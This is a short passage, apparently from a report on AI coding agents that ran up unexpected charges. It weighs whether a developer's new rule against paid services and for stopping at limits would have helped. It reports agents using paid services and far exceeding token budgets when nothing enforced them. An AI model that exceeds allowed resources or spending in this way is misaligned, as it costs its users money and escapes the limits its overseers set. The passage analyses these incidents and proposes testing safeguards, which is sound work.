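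We also can't tell from the incidents whether a stated budget would have helped. The developer now tells agents not to use paid services, and to save their progress and stop when they reach a limit, and believes this rule would have prevented the July charges. That is plausible, because an agent can follow a ban without counting anything. A token limit is harder to follow, and the coding agents in Nabi and colleagues' trial far exceeded theirs on average when nothing enforced it. To test the new rule, the developer would have to run the same job many times with and without it, using accounts where a mistake costs little.
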